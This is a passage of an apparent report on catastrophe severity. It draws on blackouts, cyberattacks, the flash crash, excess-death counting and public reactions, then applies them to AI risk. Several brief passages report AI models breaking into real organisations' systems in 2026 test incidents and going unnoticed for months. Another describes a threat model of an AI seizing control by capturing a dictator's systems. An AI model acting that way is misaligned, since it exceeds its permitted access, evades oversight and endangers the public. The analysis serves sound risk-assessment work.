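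Spain and Portugal lost power much faster on April 28, 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, traces the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high. Many of the Spanish generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect.

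Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Within another four seconds, the remaining power lines that kept Spain's grid synchronised with those of France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain had shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was on at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

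The automatic defences also failed. They normally bring supply and demand back into balance by cutting off customers when generation falls short. They couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage, because cutting off customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to push voltage up. The rest of Europe, apart from a small area of France, had no significant disturbance.

The Iberian blackout cut power to nearly 60 million people, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, pv Europe reported. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* found that online spending also fell in places outside mainland Spain that still had electricity, probably because computers on the mainland had stopped.

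CaixaBank put the blackout's cost to Spain at less than €400 million, because people made up about half of their lost spending over the next two days. The Spanish government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). Spain's main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. CaixaBank probably underestimated the total loss, because it assumed that investment, exports and government spending were unaffected. The lobby made its estimate within a day or so, with less information about the recovery.

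### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

The NotPetya attack spread through shared software. In June 2017, attackers put malicious code into an update for MeDoc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*. The code then spread across company networks through a weakness in Windows and encrypted computers' hard drives. It resembled ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack, but Russia denied responsibility.

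About 80% of the systems affected by NotPetya were in Ukraine, but the attack reached 64 other countries, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, Fortune (2018) reported. To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a clean copy of the data that controlled access to its systems. It found one in Ghana, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), which quotes a Wired investigation. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the hard drive to Britain by plane.

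NotPetya's damage also spread to companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption to the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya therefore involved both mechanisms, since a shared program gave it access to many companies at once and business relationships spread the losses further.

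The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was a purer example of common-mode failure. The security company sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information, but another supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). When Falcon tried to read the missing piece, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's count, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals and airlines had major disruptions, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. The percentage understates the disruption because large organisations that provide important services were especially likely to use Falcon.

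CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but many of the crashed computers restarted and crashed again before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again by July 29, ten days after the outage began.

### The flash crash of May 2010

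On May 6, 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the American stock market. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers. But that day, automated traders were rapidly buying and selling, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

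The futures contracts lost 5.1% of their value in 13 minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45 p.m., orders to buy the futures had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

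The pause did not immediately protect every market. Over 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade in fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. The crash was mainly a cascade, because the trading programs followed different instructions and reacted to one another.

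| | North America, 2003 | Iberia, 2025 | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Flash crash, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power lines touched trees while alarms were down | Rapid rise in voltage | Malicious update to tax software | Faulty security update | Large automated sale |
| Path | Overloaded lines | Generators disconnected in turn | Shared software, company networks, then customers | Same file on every machine | Futures, then shares |
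| Reach | 50 million people | Nearly 60 million people | Ukraine and 64 other countries | 8.5 million computers | American stock market |
| Duration | Up to two days, with longer rolling cuts in Ontario | 12 to 16 hours | Weeks at Maersk | About ten days for 99% recovery | 36 minutes |
| Deaths | Increase in New York City | 8 reported; about 167 excess deaths in Spain | None known | None known | None known |
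| Cost | $4–10 billion in the United States | €0.4–1.6 billion in Spain | About $10 billion | No official total | Most price falls reversed |
| What stopped it | Distance and areas that split off | Separation from the rest of Europe | Isolating and rebuilding computers | Withdrawing the file, then manual repair | Trading pause and returning buyers |

### Why official death tolls can be far too low

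Authorities reported eight deaths from the Iberian blackout, seven of them in Spain. Four of the eight were from causes such as carbon monoxide from generators and candle fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths less obviously linked to the blackout. They used records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died without it, allowing for temperature, holidays and the COVID pandemic. Excess deaths are the actual number of deaths minus this estimate.

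They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a likely range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. They found no clear increase in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but their range of −35 to 330 included zero.

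Over the full week, the estimate from Konstantinoudis and Riou fell to 72 deaths, with a range that also included zero, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days sooner than they otherwise would have. Whether the blackout was an intermediate catastrophe can therefore depend on the counting method. The official toll is far below a threshold of 50 deaths and the three-day estimate is well above it, but given the uncertainty, the true toll could be on either side.

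Hurricane Maria shows how much larger the gap can become when services fail for months. The storm hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some homes did not get electricity back for almost a year. The first official death toll was 64, which the government later raised to 2,975 based on a study it had commissioned. A survey by Harvard researchers suggested as many as 4,645 deaths, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. Such surveys have wide margins of error, however, because they project from a sample of households.

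The first death toll for Hurricane Maria relied on death certificates. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) explains that Puerto Rico had not adopted the American protocol for recording a disaster's direct and indirect role in a death. If someone with diabetes died because they couldn't keep insulin cold, the certificate might mention only diabetes.

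The causes of death fit this explanation. In the six months after the storm, the risk of dying from sepsis was 43% higher than a year earlier. The risk was 23% higher for Alzheimer's disease and 18% higher for cardiovascular disease. Deaths classed as accidents rose by only 62, so a count of accidents would have left out nearly all of the increase in deaths.

Cowan and colleagues recorded 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier, but this comparison understates the excess because many people had left the island. At the previous year's death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,300 deaths. It had 18,510, an excess of about 2,200. Cowan and colleagues also cite a review that accounts more carefully for people leaving and puts the excess at 3,000 to 3,500.

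Maria killed about 900 people per million in Puerto Rico, according to the government's revised toll, while the Iberian blackout killed three or four per million in Spain. Maria's longer outage explains part of this difference. But Maria also destroyed homes and blocked roads, and the Iberian blackout happened in mild weather, so the comparison can't show how many people the loss of power alone would have killed.

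### What made some failures larger than others

The number of systems that can fail together depends on how many share a component. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers because the company sent it to customers at almost the same time. If it had first sent the file to 1% of them and waited a few hours, the crash would probably have been a minor incident. The company has since started releasing updates in stages, which works best against faults that appear quickly and much less well against faults that stay hidden until a particular date or an unusual event.

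Repair time often matters more than how long the original fault lasts. The flash crash ended quickly because no equipment was broken and buyers could return within seconds. Both blackouts left most power stations usable, so engineers could restart them within hours or days. Maersk had to rebuild its computers, and Puerto Rico had to rebuild much of its grid.

People can replace a failed automatic system only if they have enough time and information. Staff in Spain had seconds to switch on the remaining reactors. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour and a half after the first alarms failed to appear, but they lacked accurate information about the grid. Stocks of essential goods can give people more time. When NotPetya stopped production at Merck, the drug company borrowed vaccines from an American government stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

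Once supplies run out, deaths probably rise faster than the length of an outage. A hospital with three days of fuel may get through a ten-hour blackout with little harm, but on the fourth day it has to move patients who depend on machines. An AI-related attack or error that keeps power off for a month could therefore be much more than 30 times as deadly as one that keeps it off for a day.

### What carries over to shared AI models

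A company that hosts an AI model can change it for every customer at once, so a bad update could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's. Repairs may be easier, because the company can often restore the previous version without visiting customers' computers. But the fault may go unnoticed for weeks if the AI system gives plausible wrong answers instead of crashing. Restoring the previous version would not undo the loans the faulty one had approved, the code it had written or the chemicals it had added to the water.

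AI could also create the kind of mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. If a grid operator uses an AI model in a distant data centre to control power stations, the grid and the data centre depend on each other. Backup generators weaken this dependence while their fuel lasts. A simple local control system that keeps working without the AI model would weaken it further.

The sharp threshold in their model is harder to apply to AI, because AI models do not usually stop working when others do. Many users can also switch to another supplier or do the task themselves. The flash crash is a closer comparison for AI agents that trade, negotiate or send one another instructions, since each could behave as designed while their reactions to one another made matters worse. A short automatic pause might help in such cases, but stopping everything in a power grid or a hospital could itself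 cause harm.

Using several models limits the largest failures, but it can make smaller ones more frequent. In the earlier example, each of 20 water companies has a 5% chance of a serious control failure in a year. If the companies split equally among four models that fail independently, the average remains one failed company a year, but failures happen more often and usually affect fewer companies at once than if all 20 used the same model.

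| Outcome in one year | All 20 use one model | Five companies use each of four models |
|---|---|---|
| At least five companies fail | 5% | 18.5% |
| At least ten companies fail | 5% | 1.4% |
| All 20 companies fail | 5% | 1 in 160,000 |

The change is a large improvement for a country that can cope with five failures but not 20. But it depends on the models failing independently, which buying from different companies does not guarantee. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and often use similar methods, so the models may share mistakes.

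Correlated mistakes can make it less effective to have one AI system check another. If two models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 400. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong in one case in 40, and the check will miss ten times as many errors.

In the test incidents of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real organisations' systems, which is a reason to doubt that models from different developers fail independently. The companies had given their models similar hacking tasks, so we can't tell from these incidents how strongly the failures are correlated. A water company would learn more by giving the same faulty sensor readings to every model it might use and counting how often the models made the same dangerous mistake.

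## How do public and government reactions change the damage?

People's reactions to a disaster can add to the damage or limit it. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it crippled the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and stronger public opposition to nuclear power. An AI disaster with few direct victims could also have large indirect effects.

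### Social amplification

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that analysts miss much of the harm from an event if they count only deaths, injuries and damaged property. They divided amplification into two stages. First, scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends pass on news of the event, each leaving some things out and stressing others. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product, moving away or demanding new laws, and these responses have effects of their own. The news tends to cause more alarm when there is a lot of it, when experts disagree in public, and when the reports are dramatic or bring to mind images such as mushroom clouds.

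People also react to what an event suggests about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because the public understands trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. AI resembles genetics research more than rail travel in this respect, so even a minor AI accident could have a high signal value.

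Public and government reactions can harm people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption of Vacherin fell by more than 25%, and the drop included cheese from French producers. Reactions can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

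Public reaction can also be too weak, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt. An AI system that made slightly worse medical decisions in thousands of hospitals might get as little attention, even if it killed more people than a dramatic attack.

Kasperson and colleagues presented these ideas as a framework because they couldn't yet predict which events people would amplify. A later analysis, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shaped their effects. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) names dread, poor understanding and distrust of institutions as important causes of amplification, and all three could apply to an AI disaster.

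### The Goiânia accident

In September 1987, two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took part of a cancer-treatment machine from an abandoned clinic. It contained radioactive caesium, which glowed blue in the dark, and people gave pieces to friends and relatives. Four people died. Staff screened more than 112,000 people and found contamination in 249, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources*.

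*Goiania Incident Case Study* (Petterson, 1988) describes the economic effects. Newspapers had covered the accident since September 28, but widespread alarm began only after an exaggerated television report on October 1. Within two weeks, wholesale prices for some of the state's farm products had fallen by as much as 50%, although the farms were outside the city and nobody found contamination in their produce. Prices of manufactured goods from the area fell by about 40%.

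Some of the money farmers lost went to wholesalers, who exaggerated how hard it was to sell the state's produce, bought it cheaply, and resold it elsewhere at nearly normal prices. When farmers discovered this, they agreed on a minimum price. By January prices were back to about 90% of their earlier level, but they had barely risen further by April. Local farmers lost perhaps $12 million, about four times what the federal government spent on monitoring, cleaning up and treating the victims.

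The government's response also added to the cost. According to the IAEA, political and public pressure led officials to set much stricter clean-up limits than a cost-benefit analysis would have supported. These limits were the main reason workers had to remove 3,500 cubic metres of waste, more than 275 lorry loads.

Goiânia is strong evidence that a small accident can hurt people who were never in danger. The exact losses are less certain, because Petterson's report was interim and relied partly on interviews with local businesses. Nevada helped pay for both this study and the original work on social amplification while it was fighting a federal plan to store nuclear waste in the state. It had an interest in evidence that even minor radiation accidents could be very costly.

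### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear can also kill people by leading them to choose a more dangerous alternative. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, including 256 on the four hijacked planes. That October, Americans flew 20% less than a year earlier. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) investigated whether some people had died on the roads because they drove instead of flying.

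Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the 1996–2000 average for that month. Before the attacks, 2001 had been a normal year, with about nine more fatal crashes a month than average. In the 12 months from October 2001, after allowing for those nine a month, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, which would raise the toll of the attacks by about half.

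Driving patterns fit this explanation. In the last three months of 2001, traffic on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 1% increase before the attacks. The extra traffic and the extra deaths disappeared after about a year. But Gigerenzer could not observe which drivers would otherwise have flown, and the estimate depends on the baseline.

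After 9/11, airport security as well as fear led people to drive instead of fly. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that delays and costs from the new security caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year. If that is right, the government's attempt to make flying safer caused some of the road deaths that followed the attacks.

Terrorist attacks don't always have this effect. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and more experience of terrorism. The number of deaths caused by avoiding a danger therefore depends heavily on the alternatives. If an AI-related failure made people distrust online pharmacies, for instance,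 the harm would be small where they could walk to a chemist and much larger where they would go without medicine.

### Deaths from the Fukushima evacuation

After an earthquake and tsunami damaged the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. More than 150,000 people had to move, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* (2023). Hurried evacuations by bus interrupted the medical care of patients in hospitals and nursing homes. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, without having received excessive radiation.

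Many more people died later. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant* (2018) reports that 75 of the 328 residents who left five nursing homes had died by the end of the year. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* reports more than 1,700 deaths indirectly related to the disaster in Fukushima Prefecture by 2015. By comparison, *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, cites an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths from the radiation, about a thirteenth as many.

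This comparison doesn't prove that the evacuation was a mistake. The estimate of 130 is for what happened after most people had left, and more people might have developed cancer if they had stayed. Some of the nursing-home residents would have died that year anyway. The count of indirect deaths also includes people whose lives the earthquake and tsunami had disrupted. Across Japan, there were 3,810 indirect deaths by the end of 2025, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), and many of the dead had lived far from the reactors. Local committees decide which deaths to include, without uniform standards, according to *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (2026).

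The evidence is strongest for the patients who died during or just after the journey. Moving them more slowly, with doctors and equipment, would probably have saved some of them. The same problem could arise if officials ordered hospitals to switch off a suspect AI system within hours.

### How common is panic?

Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli, who studied fires, earthquakes and explosions from the 1950s onwards, found that crowds rarely trample one another after a disaster. Most people look for their relatives, help strangers and try to find out what is happening. Neighbours often rescue many of the victims before professional crews arrive.

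Most of the behaviour in Petterson's study of Goiânia looks more like caution than the "generalized panic" Petterson describes. Some people left the city, but residents also called a telephone line nearly 1,400 times a day, and tens of thousands went to a stadium for screening. Petterson's main evidence that Americans would react the same way was the supposed mass panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic.

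Goiânia also shows that people may be less willing to help when the danger is invisible and could spread to them. Some doctors and dentists refused to treat patients without a certificate showing they were free of contamination. Striking nurses refused to return to work to care for victims, although they had done so in other emergencies. An engineered epidemic could discourage help in the same way, but a blackout probably would not.

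Most of the harm in these three cases came from decisions people made calmly. Driving to see relatives, cancelling a hotel booking and ordering an evacuation can all seem sensible at the time. Telling the public not to panic would therefore do little good. Explaining how the risks compare and giving people a safe alternative would be more useful.

Officials who fear panic can make matters worse by hiding information. The Soviet government admitted to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. In Goiânia, people judged whether their homes were clean by whether the radiation workers would accept water or coffee there.

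### When a disaster leads to prevention

A warning shot is a limited disaster or near miss that alerts the public and governments to a larger danger. Some people who worry about AI hope for one. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, said, "I hope this year we get a warning shot", according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics. The table compares the reforms that followed four earlier crises.

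| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | COVID-19, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None known | About 30 within three months; perhaps 9,000 later cancer deaths, a disputed figure | Few direct deaths | 7 million in official data; 19–36 million excess deaths |
| Main reforms | Better operator training and emergency planning; industry inspections | Treaties on early warning and assistance | Stricter bank rules; a new international body to monitor finance | Revised health regulations; a pandemic treaty |
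| Speed | Industry inspection body within nine months | Five months | International body in 2009, main American law in 2010 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Did they last? | Yes, and they became a model for other countries | Yes | Mostly, though Congress relaxed some bank rules in 2018 | Too early to tell; no direct enforcement, and the United States has not joined the treaty |

COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the four crises, but governments took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic treaty and less than five months to agree on the Chernobyl treaties, so the number of deaths alone doesn't determine how they respond. The policy institute Chatham House identifies four conditions that help turn a crisis into reform: people see the event as a shared emergency, someone has authority to act that others accept, institutions that can carry out decisions already exist, and the main participants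 have an interest in keeping the reforms.

The Option Space reaches similar conclusions and adds that the cause must be clear, the harm must cross borders and a workable solution must be ready. Chernobyl met these conditions. Its fallout crossed much of Europe, and scientists could trace it to one reactor. The IAEA already had technical experts, and both the Soviet Union and Western countries were members, so it could draft treaties within months. Brazil soon used the new assistance treaty, asking for international help with the Goiânia accident in 1987.

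Three Mile Island harmed no other country, so governments treated it as an American problem. The American nuclear industry responded by creating its own inspection body, which became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl. A first accident can therefore prepare the response to a second, even if it changes little internationally. But it is easy to exaggerate the effect of Three Mile Island. AI Impacts notes that before the accident, safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had cancelled many planned reactors.

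In the financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond. Chatham House points out that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. COVID-19 affected every country, but the World Health Organization had no power to enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and China and the United States argued about where the virus came from.

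An AI-assisted cyberattack might resemble the WannaCry attack of May 2017. In one day, the ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but almost no new international regulation followed, because no institution had the authority to create it.

These explanations fit the past well, partly because Chatham House and The Option Space already knew how each crisis had turned out. With only a handful of cases and at least four conditions, many explanations would fit. The Fukushima accident provides a modest check, because it had a clear cause and the IAEA was ready to act, but the accident did much less harm abroad than Chernobyl. Governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. This supports the idea that harm across borders matters, though one more case cannot establish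 it.

If the conditions are right, a worldwide financial crash would probably lead to the strongest reforms of the six reference scenarios, because central banks already work together. A cyberattack or infrastructure error in one country would be more likely to change that country's rules. After an engineered epidemic, governments might again argue about its origin. A seizure of power is the least promising case for reform, because the people who benefited from it would control the investigation and the new laws.

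### Repression, escalation and the wrong remedy

A shock can also give leaders an excuse to do what they already wanted. In February 1933 a fire badly damaged the German parliament building. Hitler's government blamed a communist plot, and the next day it suspended freedom of speech and the press. After an AI-assisted attack, a government could similarly expand surveillance or take control of the most capable models. These powers might prevent a second attack, but they would also make an AI-assisted seizure of power easier.

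Escalation is another danger. The United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 with two wars, one of them against Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. It might be even harder to find out who was responsible for an AI-related disaster. The Option Space notes that investigators would have to separate the model's own behaviour from its owner's choices and from deliberate misuse. Investigators of the South Korean breaches had not agreed whether one person or a group was responsible. If an attack had shut down the country's power grid instead, the government might have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether a foreign state was involved.

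Even peaceful reforms can restrict the wrong technology. "Mad cow" disease spread through cattle feed in Britain and had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts lists it among the events that strengthened European opposition to genetically modified crops. AI Impacts is less confident about the examples it did not study in depth, and other events in the same years, such as the cloning of Dolly the sheep, may have contributed. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on the most visible chatbots while the control software that caused the disaster stayed in use.

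A poor law passed in a crisis may still be better than no law, because governments can improve it later. But improving it can be harder once public attention fades and companies adapt to the existing rules. Governments are more likely to choose a useful remedy if experts have prepared detailed proposals before a disaster.

### AI companies prepare for the aftermath

AI companies are already planning for a public backlash. Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 9, 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Much of the planning focused on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the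 laws that would follow.

OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said the scenarios were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

The article is good evidence that companies are preparing, since OpenAI confirmed part of it, but weak evidence that a disaster is close. The insiders are anonymous, and the article doesn't give their number or any probabilities. If they meant that a disaster was more likely than not within a year, their estimate would be at least 12 times the roughly 4% a year implied by the LEAP experts' answers. But they may have meant a much smaller event than the one in the LEAP survey. Insiders may know about dangerous models that the public has not seen, but they may also want politicians to take their proposals seriously.

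The planners expected Democrats to gain power in the November 2026 midterm elections and try to shut down AI quickly. One Democratic aide was hopeful that the parties would work together, citing the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Congress approved emergency spending both times, but that is much easier than agreeing on lasting rules. Curi also notes that slowing data centre construction could hurt the economy, and that no government can recall the many capable models people have already downloaded.

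### When the cause may still be active

None of the four crises in the table is a close guide to how people would behave after an AI-related disaster. In Goiânia, the danger was largely over once workers had found and removed the caesium, which could not copy itself or change its behaviour when they arrived. After an AI-related disaster, officials might not know whether the system was still running, whether copies existed elsewhere or whether an attacker was preparing to use it again.

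Terrorism and epidemics are closer comparisons for an AI catastrophe because the danger can continue while people respond. After the attacks of September 2001, nobody knew whether more would follow, and many Americans avoided flying for months. COVID-19 remained active for years while people argued about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. An AI system or the person using it might also be able to read a government's plans, which a virus cannot do. The disaster could also cut off the internet and telephones, which officials and families would need to share accurate information.

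The response would be harder still if people depended on the system they suspected. Suppose an AI model helps to monitor patients in 500 hospitals, and doctors think it caused several deaths in one of them. Switching it off everywhere for a week would slow treatment and cause 30 deaths. Leaving it on would cause 300 deaths if the other hospitals had the same fault, and none if they didn't. Switching it off would therefore save lives on average only if the chance of a shared fault was above 10%. Officials would have to estimate that chance within hours, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its own models.

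## Can a limited catastrophe lead to collapse or extinction?

A catastrophe that leaves most people alive may still make a later one more likely. An attack that destroyed a country's public health laboratories might kill few people, but the next epidemic could then spread for weeks before anyone noticed. Anyone who ranks catastrophes by severity therefore has to count their effect on later dangers as well as direct deaths.

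For a single later danger, the calculation is:

total expected deaths = D + (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here D is the number of people the event kills directly, and L is the number the later catastrophe would kill. The chance of that later catastrophe is p₀ without the event and p₁ after it.

The invented example below compares an epidemic with a mistaken missile strike by one nuclear power on another. The later danger is a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. If neither event happens, the chance of that war is 2%.

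| | Epidemic | Mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of nuclear war afterwards | 2.1% | 3% |
| Added expected deaths from war | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Total expected deaths | 1,500,000 | 5,020,000 |

The strike directly kills a fiftieth as many people as the epidemic, but its total is more than three times as high. This ranking depends on how much the strike raises the chance of war, which nobody can measure. If the increase were less than about 0.3 percentage points, the strike would rank below the epidemic, and there have been far too few nuclear crises to tell whether the true increase is 0.2 points or a whole point.

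The change can also be negative. If the strike frightened both governments into reforms that cut the chance of war to 1.9%, its total would be minus 480,000, so on average it would save more lives than it took.

### Risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. He borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers count the deaths from each disease and also estimate how many people would die if nobody smoked. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thought that ruling out war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or 1.7 percentage points. That could be more than the risk from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

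The 1.7-point figure is discounted for the chance that no great-power war happens, so a war that did break out would add more. If the chance of one this century is one in three, its outbreak would add about 5 points. These are one person's judgements, but they show how an event that probably would not end humanity could still account for a noticeable share of the danger.

Risk factors overlap, so one death can count towards more than one total. A death from lung cancer, for example, can count towards both cancer and smoking. Likewise, deaths in a nuclear war that followed a cyberattack would count towards both the cyberattack and military escalation scenarios. The two totals can still be compared, but adding them would count the same deaths twice.

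### How one disaster could lead to another

War is the most direct route from a limited catastrophe to a much larger one. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. An event such as a blackout would be more dangerous at a time of such tension than in a calmer decade, because a government might mistake it for the start of an attack.

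A disaster can also use up the people and money that a society needs for the next one. Suppose a region has 1,000 spare hospital beds. If either contaminated water or a disease outbreak puts 800 people in hospital, everyone gets a bed. But if each puts 800 people in hospital in the same week, 600 people have no bed. Someone who studied each event separately would not have expected a shortage.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. In a polycrisis, several crises interact and do more damage than they would have done separately. Bales argues that AI could cause many different harms, that these could make one another worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. The interaction would come mainly from damage to society's ability to solve problems, which could happen in four ways:

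- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and attempted coups, which weaken the state.
- Repeated disasters could exhaust institutions and the public. COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power would have less reason to act.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

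Bales wanted to show that this outcome is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He deliberately concentrated on what might go wrong, but AI could also strengthen computer security or help governments work better. The argument gives good reasons to think p₁ can be higher than p₀, but it doesn't show how much higher. Some disasters leave a society better prepared in certain ways. Ord notes that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also encouraged innovation in vaccines.

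Lasting authoritarian rule is a different danger, because institutions could become too strong as well as too weak. Bales suggests that AI could first weaken a state, making a coup easier, and then give the new rulers surveillance and autonomous weapons that would make them very hard to remove.

Concentrated power might also make it easier for an AI to take over. Bales mentions a theory that Spain found it easier to conquer large parts of South America than of North America because power in the south was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture much of it. Similarly, an AI seeking control of a dictatorship might need to capture only the systems that serve one leader. The comparison is loose, but it is a reason to rank the seizure-of-power scenario higher than we would based on its direct death toll alone.

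### Sudden and gradual routes to an existential catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a long series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

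Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2035. Years of faked videos, mass surveillance and misleading financial products have destroyed much of the public's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

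Four of the six reference scenarios appear in this story: cyberattack, infrastructure error, financial crash and military escalation. Each could look survivable if an analyst ranked it as though it happened in an otherwise healthy world.

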